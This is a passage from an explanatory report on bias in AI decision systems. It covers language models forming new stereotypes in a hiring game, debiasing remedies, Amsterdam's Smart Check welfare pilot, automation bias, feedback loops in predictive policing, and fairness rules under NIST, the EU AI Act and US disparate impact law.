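The tests described so far look for prejudices that a model might have picked up from people. A model can also form new ones while it works. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a hiring game that psychologists had already tried on people. The player fills 40 jobs in a fictional city. For each job, the player chooses between four applicants, one from each of four made-up groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and learns at once whether the chosen applicant succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player isn't told this.

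The jobs fall into four classes, with doctors in one and janitors in another, for example. For each group, let p be the share of its hires in each class. The researchers measured how far the player sorted groups into classes with a stratification index:

2 − average over the groups of H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, because H is then 2 for each group. The index is 2 if each group's hires are all in a single class.

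| Player | Index | A pattern that would give this index |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | Uneven only by chance |
| People | 0.84 | Each group has 70% of its hires in one class, 20% in another and 10% in a third |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 | 85% in one class and 15% in another |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 97.5% in one class and 2.5% in another |

*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) lists 15 models, while the 2025 version lists 16. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors did. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered without reasoning first. The newer models do better on standard question benchmarks, so a buyer relying on those benchmarks would have leaned toward the models that did worst in this study.

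The cause is too little exploration. Suppose the first doctor the model hires is a Tufa, who succeeds. The model now has evidence that Tufa make good doctors and none about the other groups, so it hires another Tufa. A player that stays with a group until someone fails will make 10 hires on average before switching, because only 1 in 10 fails. With 40 jobs in four classes, each class has about 10 vacancies, and the chance that the first group chosen fills all ten, without the player trying the other groups, is 0.9⁹, or 39%. This is the selective labels problem again, since the player sees outcomes only for people it hired.

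Nothing in the game corrects the mistake. All the groups are equally good, so the player can expect 36 successes whomever it hires and loses no points for sorting people by group. The model's behavior is consistent with its instruction to make as many good hires as possible.

If low exploration is the cause, frequent failures should force the model to try other groups. When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, sorting fell, but not in every case. Llama 4 Maverick had an index of 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. The groups' places also changed from one run to the next, which suggests that the models were learning from early luck instead of reacting to the names. But Claude Sonnet 4's pattern was much more consistent between runs when it answered directly, so the names or their order may have played a part.

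The researchers then tried to get the models to explore. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, had no significant effect in three of four models, probably because the models already strongly favored certain groups. At a temperature of 1.5, odds of 99 to 1 for one group over another only fall to about 21 to 1. Asking the model to be fair helped somewhat. Awarding a bonus of 1/(1 + n) points for each hire, where n is the number of people from that group already hired in that class of job, worked by far the best. The first Tufa doctor earns a full extra point and the second only half, so hiring a doctor from a group with fewer doctors earns a larger bonus. With this bonus, nearly all the models except Gemini sorted the groups into job classes less than random choice would.

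A US employer could not simply copy this, because rewarding a tool for choosing people by race risks disparate treatment. If groups really differ in their success rates, perhaps because of education, the bonus can also reduce the number of successful hires. The game is also an extreme case because its applicants differ only in their group. In a variation about resettling refugees, telling the models each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70, compared with 0.42 for hair color and the shape of a tattoo. Real applications contain more information than age and education. The risk of bias is greatest for a system that keeps a memory of past hires and has little other information about applicants.

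### Comparing the remedies

Prompt instructions are the only remedy available to every deployer. They cost almost nothing, but the evidence that they work is weak. Besides the failures that Karvonen and Marks found, Keita and colleagues cite one study in which fairness instructions reduced bias against disabled applicants and another in which they only hid racial bias. The hiring game suggests that a specific, measurable goal works better than a general appeal to fairness.

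Further training can change a model's behavior in all its uses at once. The experiment with partisan tweets shows how strongly new text can shift a model, and developers can use the same process to reduce bias. But it is hard to know what the model has learned. If training rewards it for declining to answer sensitive questions, its benchmark scores will improve while the associations found by Bai and colleagues remain.

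Karvonen and Marks edited the model's internal representations instead. As a language model reads, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, which mathematicians treat as a point in space. The average point for résumés with Black names differs from the average for White names, and the line between the two averages gives a direction that tracks race. Let u be that direction, with length 1, and x the point for a new résumé. The edit replaces x with

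x − (x · u)u + cu

where x · u measures how far x lies along the direction and c is a fixed value. If Black names typically score 3 along the direction and White names 1, setting c to 2 gives everyone a 2 and leaves the other directions alone. The researchers found the directions for race and sex from a simple artificial dataset, yet the edit also worked in realistic hiring prompts. Bias usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, with little loss of performance.

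This is the strongest of the three results for hiring, but a deployer that rents a model over the internet can't access its internal numbers, and would need the provider's help or an open-weight model to make the edit. The edit also removes only what lies along the chosen directions. A model might represent dialect or disability along other directions, which a team would have to find and test separately.

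| Remedy | Who can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Any deployer | Often fail in realistic settings |
| Further training | The provider, or anyone with an open-weight model | May teach the model to avoid the question |
| Editing internal representations | Anyone with access to the model's internals | Removes only the traits the team looked for |

### Identical treatment or relevant differences

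Every paired test assumes that the model should give both versions the same answer, which is reasonable for two identical résumés. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this standard is wrong for many other questions. For example, US law makes men but not women subject to a military draft, so a model that gives the same answer for both sexes is wrong. They also argue that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because of the stereotype about Muslims.

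A benchmark of 16,000 questions in eight scenarios tested whether ten models distinguish between groups when they should. This ability was separate from the kinds of fairness that other benchmarks measure, and existing methods of reducing bias can make it worse. A model trained to ignore group membership may also ignore it when a question about the military draft depends on it. Removing the direction that represents sex inside a model carries a similar risk if the provider applies the edit to every use.

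Appealing to "relevant differences" could let stereotypes back in. Wang and colleagues partly address this by separating questions of fact, such as who is subject to the draft, from questions of value, such as which insult is worse. They treat mere associations as a third category. A tester can check answers to factual questions against a source, but people with different values will disagree about questions of value, and a benchmark's answers to those reflect its writers' views. Some cases are hard to place in any category. For example, when asking where to apply to university, one Black student may welcome a list of historically Black colleges and another may find it presumptuous.

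Critics also dispute why models do badly on these questions. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can recognize the differences, but when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it in one step, they default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Prompting models to identify which differences matter before making the decision outperformed single-step prompts on four benchmarks and ten models. If this explanation is right, a deployer can recover some of the ability through prompting, without retraining.

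The same prompt would be a poor choice for screening résumés because it would encourage the model to look for differences between men and women that the employer may not lawfully use. A deployer therefore has to decide for each task whether group membership may affect the answer, and then test for that. A hiring tool should give the same result when only the applicant's name changes, while a chatbot that explains the military draft should give different answers for men and women.

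## Putting the system to use and watching it

Tests before release cover the people, task and working habits the testers expected, all of which can change once an organization starts using the system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, notes that even models that passed extensive testing do not always perform as expected in real use. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), a practitioner at a large technology company says their team removes the biases it knows about and then waits for users' reactions, because "it is not rare we detect some other bias" after release.

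### A different population or purpose

Suppose a fraud model catches 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. If its developers test it on 1,000 applications, half of which deserve investigation, it flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly, so its precision is 70%. If only 70 of the next 1,000 real applications deserve investigation, the same model flags 49 correctly and 279 wrongly. Its precision falls to 15%, and nearly twice as many innocent people face an investigation. Any group that the model wrongly flags more often than others bears a disproportionate share of the increase.

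People can also start using a system for something it wasn't designed to do. NIST describes an algorithm that US cities used to coordinate housing for homeless people. Its developers designed it for a first screening and began phasing it out after several cities used it as a full assessment. Chicago's police similarly withdrew a model that predicted who might be involved in gun violence, citing unintended use. Testing a system's fairness in its original task reveals little about its fairness in the new one, because the errors have different consequences.

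### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It was supposed to flag fewer people, find more real errors and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

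Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them the model, ran their tests on its own records, and shared only totals to protect applicants' privacy. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes the magazine's account.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

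The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse's figures for the first version show how much the model's apparent fairness depended on that choice.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
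| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people who did not need investigating, they were 70% more likely to be flagged. The city's measure made the gap look smaller because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants were labeled in the data as worth investigating. Those labels came from caseworkers and investigators, whose judgment might be biased. The measure is practical in live use, though, because a city can calculate it by investigating only the people it flags.

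In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and experts checked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found that they had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

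The team then reweighted the training data by nationality, which almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It did not try to correct other disparities, and the gap between parents and non-parents grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to groups such as migrant women. But the City of Amsterdam stated in its public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it selected cases better than staff did.

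### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had but was no better at finding the cases that deserved investigation. The bias also changed direction, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

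Lighthouse attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed and the pilot wrongly flagged more Dutch than non-Dutch people. Equalizing the city's measure on data that labeled more non-Dutch applicants as suspicious would leave non-Dutch applicants with the higher false positive rate. If those rates had carried over to a population in which nearly everyone was innocent, the pilot should have wrongly flagged more non-Dutch people.

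Chance may have played a part. With 800 applicants of each sex, a 22% difference would be within the range of chance if the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, and just outside it if the model wrongly flagged 20%. The accounts also disagree about whether the pilot had a comparison group. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers, while the Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, the city could not tell whether its caseworkers would have made the same mistakes that summer.

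Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said a pilot with such bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

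Welfare recipients' representatives had objected much earlier. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer facts and drop age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Koning thought the council was too emotional about the subject and afraid of another scandal. The council had reason to be afraid, since the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

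The council's objection would have stood whatever the bias tests showed, because a model that wrongly flagged every group equally would still have sent innocent people to investigators. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, makes the fair point that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own test had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council has always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

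Stopping was still reasonable, because the model had failed at both of its main tasks. Returning to caseworkers would be easier to justify if the city had then tried to correct their bias too.

### Whether human reviewers correct the bias

Organizations often answer concerns about a biased model by saying that a person makes the final decision. That person may accept the model's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias.

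Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen candidates for 16 jobs. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five résumés. Two belonged to White men, two to equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one to an unqualified decoy. The researchers discarded rounds in which people picked the decoy, so in every remaining round people chose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's advice and based its moderate bias on measurements of three real language models. The results below are for the high-paid jobs.

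| AI's advice | How often the AI favored White men | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White men | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward White men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no bias of their own but reproduced whatever bias the software had. The advice often swayed even people who rated it as poor. The study's design made deference easy, though, because the four real candidates were equally good and participants lost nothing by using the AI to break a tie. A recruiter with a clearly better candidate might resist the advice. The participants were also recruited online and were not necessarily professionals.

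The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) also reports that bias fell by 13% when participants began with a test of unconscious associations. The paper's evidence for this is weaker than that figure suggests, because none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was statistically significant, and in the rounds with Asian candidates the shift came from choosing fewer Asian men for low-paid jobs.

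Professionals do not seem to be much better at telling good advice from bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. The European Commission (2025), which ran the study, reports that the staff followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. In an earlier note, the Commission (2024) said they largely ignored the advice. Both can be true if the staff seldom followed either system. In that case, their own bias was as much a problem as the software's, and the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it.

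Human review did help at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared how often qualified women and men were selected for 58,765 vacancies. Recruiters could look at the software's suggested candidates or skip them and search a database of 180,000 CVs. Recruiters' lists were fairer than the software's, and the fairest came from recruiters who first went through the suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

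This is not a controlled experiment, because recruiters decided which vacancies to use the suggestions for, partly by industry and difficulty, so the two sets of jobs may differ. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The working conditions may explain why the result differs from that of the Washington study. The portal hid names, photographs and gender, and recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy. They could also add people the software had missed, rather than only approve or reject its suggestions.

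Reviewers who override software may do so unevenly. Suppose a tool recommends jail for 100 defendants in each of two groups, and judges release 40 from the first group and 20 from the second. Then 60 people from the first group and 80 from the second go to jail, even though the tool treated the groups alike. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other work in which overrides were common. Some judges did better than the algorithm. But Black people received longer sentences, which suggests that bias may also drive some overrides.

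Telling reviewers about the software's bias may help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compares parole decisions that people made alone, with an AI's advice, and with the advice plus an explanation of its fairness. It reports that the explanation made decisions fairer. An organization can check its reviewers by having them judge a sample of cases before they see the advice, and by comparing how often they override it for each group. It can also slip in some cases where the advice is deliberately wrong, as long as nobody acts on the decisions in those cases.

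### Decisions that shape later data

Suppose two districts have the same true rate of food safety violations, but past records show 60 in district A and 40 in district B. The city sends each round of 100 inspections to the district with more records, and a tenth of inspections find a violation. After one round, A has 70 records and B still has 40. This appears to confirm the software's prediction, so the city sends the next round to A as well.

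| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 round, all inspections in A | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| After 10 rounds, all inspections in A | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| After 10 rounds, inspections split in proportion to records | 120 | 80 | 60% |

Splitting the inspections stops the gap from growing in percentage terms, but the original error remains however much data the city collects.

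*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this problem mathematically, building on Kristian Lum and William Isaac's 2016 simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California. The model is an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, colored by district. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits that district. If the visit uncovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same color. When crime rates are equal, the long-run share of each color is random and depends on the starting balls. If the urn starts with 60 balls for one district and 40 for the other, the first district's share will usually settle between 50% and 70%, and more data will not correct it.

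Ensign and colleagues prove that if the two districts' rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the district with more crime. This can take a very long time, so the result is often more alarming than it should be. On average, the 11% district's record grows in proportion to the 10% district's record raised to the power 1.1. If both districts start with 50 records, the 10% district's record would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before the 11% district's was nine times as large.

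The loop runs much faster when software always picks the top district, as in the inspection example, or discards old records. When Ensign and colleagues let 1% of the records expire each day in a simulation using Oakland data, the system was sending all officers to just one of the two districts within 1,000 days, although that district's correct share was 57%.

Crimes that residents report reduce the effect because they don't depend on where officers go. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the formula gives that Oakland district about 60% of visits, close to the correct 57%. But this assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

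Random inspection is the simplest remedy. If the city assigns 20 of every 100 inspections at random, each district gets about 10 per round. After 50 rounds, about 500 random inspections in each district will have found roughly 50 violations, which shows that the rates are similar. The city would miss few violations by doing this. If the true rates were 10% and 11%, moving 10 inspections to the district with fewer violations would find one fewer violation every ten rounds.

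Ensign and colleagues propose filtering out crimes discovered in each district in proportion to how often officers visit it. If officers go to one district 90% of the time and the other 10%, the filter discards 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. If the crime rates are equal and 100 visits produce 9 discoveries in the first district and 1 in the second, the filter keeps an average of 0.9 from each. This works without changing the software, but it needs some visits to every district. Neither remedy helps if inspectors are stricter in one district than another, because the records would be skewed even with equal visits.

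Decisions can change people as well as the records about them. Baumann distinguishes five kinds of feedback loop, including one in which a decision based on a prediction affects the predicted outcome. A lender that charges a borrower more because it expects a default makes the payments harder to afford. If the borrower then defaults, the prediction seems to have been right. *FairSense* (2025) simulates such loops before release to see which settings keep a system fair over time. The simulation can only include loops that the developers have thought of, so it does not replace watching the real system.

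### A monitoring plan

Rao and colleagues found wide agreement that organizations should monitor deployed AI, but few validated methods for doing it. They list who should monitor and how often among the open questions, so a deployer has to decide both itself, preferably before launch, when nobody yet has a result to defend. A plan for a welfare model like Amsterdam's might look like this, with illustrative alarm levels.

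| What to track each month, by group | Investigate if | Pause the system if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | The gap exceeds 2 standard errors | The gap exceeds 3 standard errors and one group's rate is at least 1.25 times another's |
| Share of investigations that find a real error | It falls below the caseworkers' rate | It stays below for three months |
| Share of flags that reviewers override | One group's rate is 1.5 times another's | A check of the files finds no good reason for the difference |
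| Make-up of the applicants | A group's share moves 5 points from the test data | The team cannot retest on the new mix |
| Errors in a random sample of unflagged applications | One group has clearly more or fewer than another | The model is missing serious errors mainly in one group |

Two alarm levels are useful because monthly checks, like tests of many jobs at once, produce false alarms. Over a year, a fair system has a 46% chance of exceeding two standard errors at least once, but only about a 3% chance of exceeding three. Real problems take longer to detect at the stricter level, especially in small groups, so the team should also add up results over several months. A single case of severe harm is reason to act without waiting for statistics.

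Appeals can reveal problems that the monthly figures miss, such as a form that confuses people who read Dutch poorly. But counting them is not enough. Suppose the city turns down 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 100 appeal and 40 win. In the second, 20 appeal and 12 win. The first group has more successful appeals, but the second has the higher success rate, 60% against 40%. People who appeal differ from people who don't, so neither figure gives the true error rate. The city should also re-examine a random sample of cases that nobody appealed.

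People can't appeal against a system they don't know about. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warns in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that gaps in regulation leave some without redress. Decision letters should therefore say that software was involved and explain how to ask for a human review. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to deployers who are less able to spot or prevent harm. A deployer's contract should at least require the provider to share the records the deployer needs for monitoring and to announce every change to the model.

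The plan should name one person who can stop the system without permission from the people who depend on it. This person must be able to withstand the kind of pressure that led UK police chiefs to lower their face-search threshold again. The organization also needs a way to carry on without the software, and should test that alternative for bias too. After a shutdown, someone must review the decisions the system influenced and correct the wrong ones, starting with those affecting people who are still under investigation or waiting for money.

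## Judging whether harmful bias has been managed: standards and laws

A regulator, buyer or court judging an organization needs evidence that it carried out its monitoring plan and that the results were acceptable. Most standards and laws specify what an organization must do and write down, but few limit how large a disparity may remain.

### What an assessor can ask for

| Evidence | A useful answer | A warning sign |
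|---|---|---|
| Record of choices | The targets, models and fairness measures the team rejected, with dates and reasons | All the reasons date from after the test results |
| Tests by group | Rates and margins of error for each group, on people like those the system will affect | One pooled score |
| Reasons for accepting what remains | Who bears the harm, what reducing it further would cost and who approved it | "In line with the industry" |
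| Proof of monitoring | Monthly figures, the alarms they set off and what staff did about them | A plan with no results |

Assessors in some fields already ask for this kind of evidence. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The framework has sections on testing, documentation, performance monitoring and independent challenge.

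Complete records do not prove that a system is fair. The hiring vendor pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before release and published a reassuring analysis of its pooled results, yet outside researchers later found adverse impact at 82 positions. A company without records might still happen to treat every group alike, but no one, including the company, could tell whether its next model would do the same.

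An assessor should therefore test some results independently. Suppose a hospital reports that its model misses 20% of sick patients in each of two groups. The assessor takes the records of 400 sick patients from each group and counts the misses. The measured gap between the two miss rates will have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, which gives the assessor an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 8 points. The test could easily fail to detect a smaller gap, so detecting none would not confirm that the miss rates are equal.

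### The NIST framework's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the management of AI risks into four functions: govern (responsibilities and policies), map (the system's purpose and whom it could harm), measure (testing) and manage (the organization's response to the results). Applied to Amsterdam's welfare model, they might lead to these questions.

| Function | Question about bias | What happened in Amsterdam |
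|---|---|---|
| Govern | Who can stop the system? | The official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot |
| Map | Whom could errors hurt, and is AI needed at all? | Welfare recipients' representatives objected that the experiment was disproportionate |
| Measure | Does the system wrongly flag some groups more often? | The city compared groups before and during the pilot |
| Manage | Should the city fix the model, accept the gap or stop? | It reweighted the data, tried again and stopped |

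Measure 2.11 is the item that deals directly with bias. It calls for an organization to evaluate the fairness and bias issues it identified in the map function and document the results. It doesn't specify a fairness metric, which groups to compare or how large a gap between them is acceptable. If Amsterdam had never identified migrant women as a group at risk, it could have satisfied Measure 2.11 without testing how the model treated them. An organization could also find a very large gap between groups and satisfy the measure by documenting it, without reducing it.

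Other items cover some of what Measure 2.11 omits. Measure 1.1 calls for documenting risks that the organization will not or cannot measure, such as bias against a group whose members it can't identify. Measure 1.3 calls for involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. Measure 2.3 calls for tests under conditions similar to those of actual use, and Measure 3.3 for a way to report problems and appeal decisions. Under Manage 1.1, the organization decides whether to go ahead with the system. If it does, Manage 1.4 calls for documenting the remaining risks that buyers and users face. A job applicant is usually neither, so an assessor should ask separately about risks to the people the system makes decisions about.

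The NIST framework is voluntary, and NIST states that the actions in it are not a checklist and that organizations may choose among them. A vendor can therefore say that it uses the framework without having carried out Measure 2.11. A buyer should ask which actions the vendor carried out and request the results.

This flexibility makes sense because a police face search and a hospital care program need different fairness measures, and a single numerical limit would be wrong for at least one of them. But it also means that two organizations can both follow the framework and reach opposite conclusions about the same disparity.

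### The instruction to revise the framework

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to a note in the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Govern 3 is an obvious candidate for removal, since it gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes." Measure 2.11 contains none of those words, so NIST could follow the instruction literally and keep the duty to evaluate bias. NIST may also go further, since it describes fairness partly in terms of equity and has already dropped that word from its digital identity guidelines. Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025) reports that "equity" appeared more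 than 30 times in the first two drafts and not at all in the final version.

In August 2026, the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still described the revision as in progress, and NIST does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Organizations can keep using the 2023 text, since it was never binding. In July 2026, NIST also released draft templates for documenting datasets and models, with comments open until September 16, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. The templates are for documents that companies publish, so they could help outsiders who have no right to see internal records.

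### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, checking data for bias will become a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the AI Act lists many of these systems, including ones that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help decide who receives welfare. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must:

- examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination;
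- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases;
- identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to address them;
- state their assumptions about what the data measure.

The last duty can help expose badly chosen targets. The developers of the health-cost algorithm would have had to write down that they were using spending to represent need, and a reader might then have questioned that assumption. Article 10 also specifically covers cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a city sends inspectors to the district where it has recorded the most violations.

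The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, and suited to the place where the system will operate. In its summary on the same page, the Commission says the data must be "free of errors," but the binding text requires this only "to the best extent possible," so mistakes in a provider's records don't by themselves break the law.

Article 10 does not require equal results, and it concerns data more than models. In the earlier example that used one cutoff for two groups, the records were accurate and represented both groups in proportion, yet the model was wrong about a fifth of the smaller group. A provider with data like that could meet the quality requirements and still sell an unfair system. The provider must also look for possible biases, which might reveal the problem, but only if it compared the model's errors by group.

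These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU regulation that created Article 4a, the exception for using sensitive data to detect bias, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said that standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much.

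Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Providers that regularly retrain a model on new data will have a motive to argue that the design has not changed significantly, although retraining can alter how the model treats each group. Existing EU discrimination law applies to all these systems in the meantime.

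### Who decides which bias is unwanted

Article 10 of the AI Act does not specify which measures count as "appropriate." CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards that will provide the detail. Once they publish a standard, the European Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. If the Commission accepts the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it benefit from a "presumption of conformity," according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. This means authorities start from the assumption that the provider complies with the requirements the standard covers.

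The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the fast-tracked work covers bias, and that critics think using fewer drafters weakens the principle of consensus. Supporters reply that the public can still comment before adoption. The bias draft is dated November 2026, so a finished standard by the end of 2026 looks unlikely.

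The public summary in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, describes the draft's requirements for assessing and treating bias. The draft covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from algorithmic factors such as design choices, so its scope is wider than the data duties in Article 10. The summary doesn't give the individual requirements, so readers have to order the full draft from DIN's publisher to see them.

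According to its summary, the draft covers bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer," as judged by what they specified for the system. On a plain reading, the organizations that build and use a system help decide which of its biases count. Amsterdam, for example, corrected its model for nationality but not for the gap between parents and non-parents. If a city's specification listed only nationality as a concern, that gap might not count as "unwanted."

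The same sentence includes the phrase "in the context of the AI Act," which limits that freedom. A provider can't make illegal discrimination acceptable by leaving it out of a specification, because Article 10 covers it regardless. The provider's discretion matters most for disparities that are harmful but not clearly illegal, such as worse service for people who speak a regional dialect. An assessor should therefore start by reading the specification and checking who was left out of it.

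Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, raise the broader objection that lawmakers have handed difficult moral questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle the questions themselves, and they may never get companies and campaigners with opposing interests to agree. The resulting standard could be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. Davis and Schmidt concede that this arrangement is easier to criticize than to improve on, since legislators could hardly write testing rules for every use of AI. In January 2025, the Commission responded to some of these concerns with a draft instruction to CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights.

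Providers that don't want to wait can use ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), an international document known as TS 12791. It covers a system's life from identifying stakeholders and setting acceptance criteria, through annotation, testing and monitoring, to disposal. It also has sections on procurement and on models that somebody else trained.

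| | prEN 18283 | ISO/IEC TS 12791 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft dated November 2026 | Published in 2024 and adopted in Europe provisionally, for three years at first |
| Systems covered | AI systems in general | Systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number |
| Effect under the AI Act | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission accepts the final version | No such presumption |

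TS 12791 covers classification and regression tasks. It suits a lender's model better than a chatbot, because writing a letter is neither of these in the usual sense. Davis and Schmidt add that it avoids the dispute over what bias is and how to treat it. A provider that follows the specification can show that it worked methodically, but still has to defend its choice of fairness measure.

### The three steps of a US disparate impact case

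US law approaches the problem from the result. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, a company that required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well. The requirements shut out far more Black than White applicants. Congress wrote the resulting doctrine into Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. A case has three steps:

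1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by presenting an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose a tool recommends 50% of White applicants and 38% of Black applicants, and the employer proves that the tool's scores predict performance. An expert for an applicant challenging the tool then trains a version that predicts performance equally well and recommends 46% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The two sides now dispute whether the second model is as good and whether its smaller gap would hold for new applicants. It often doesn't hold when the search for alternative models used a small dataset.

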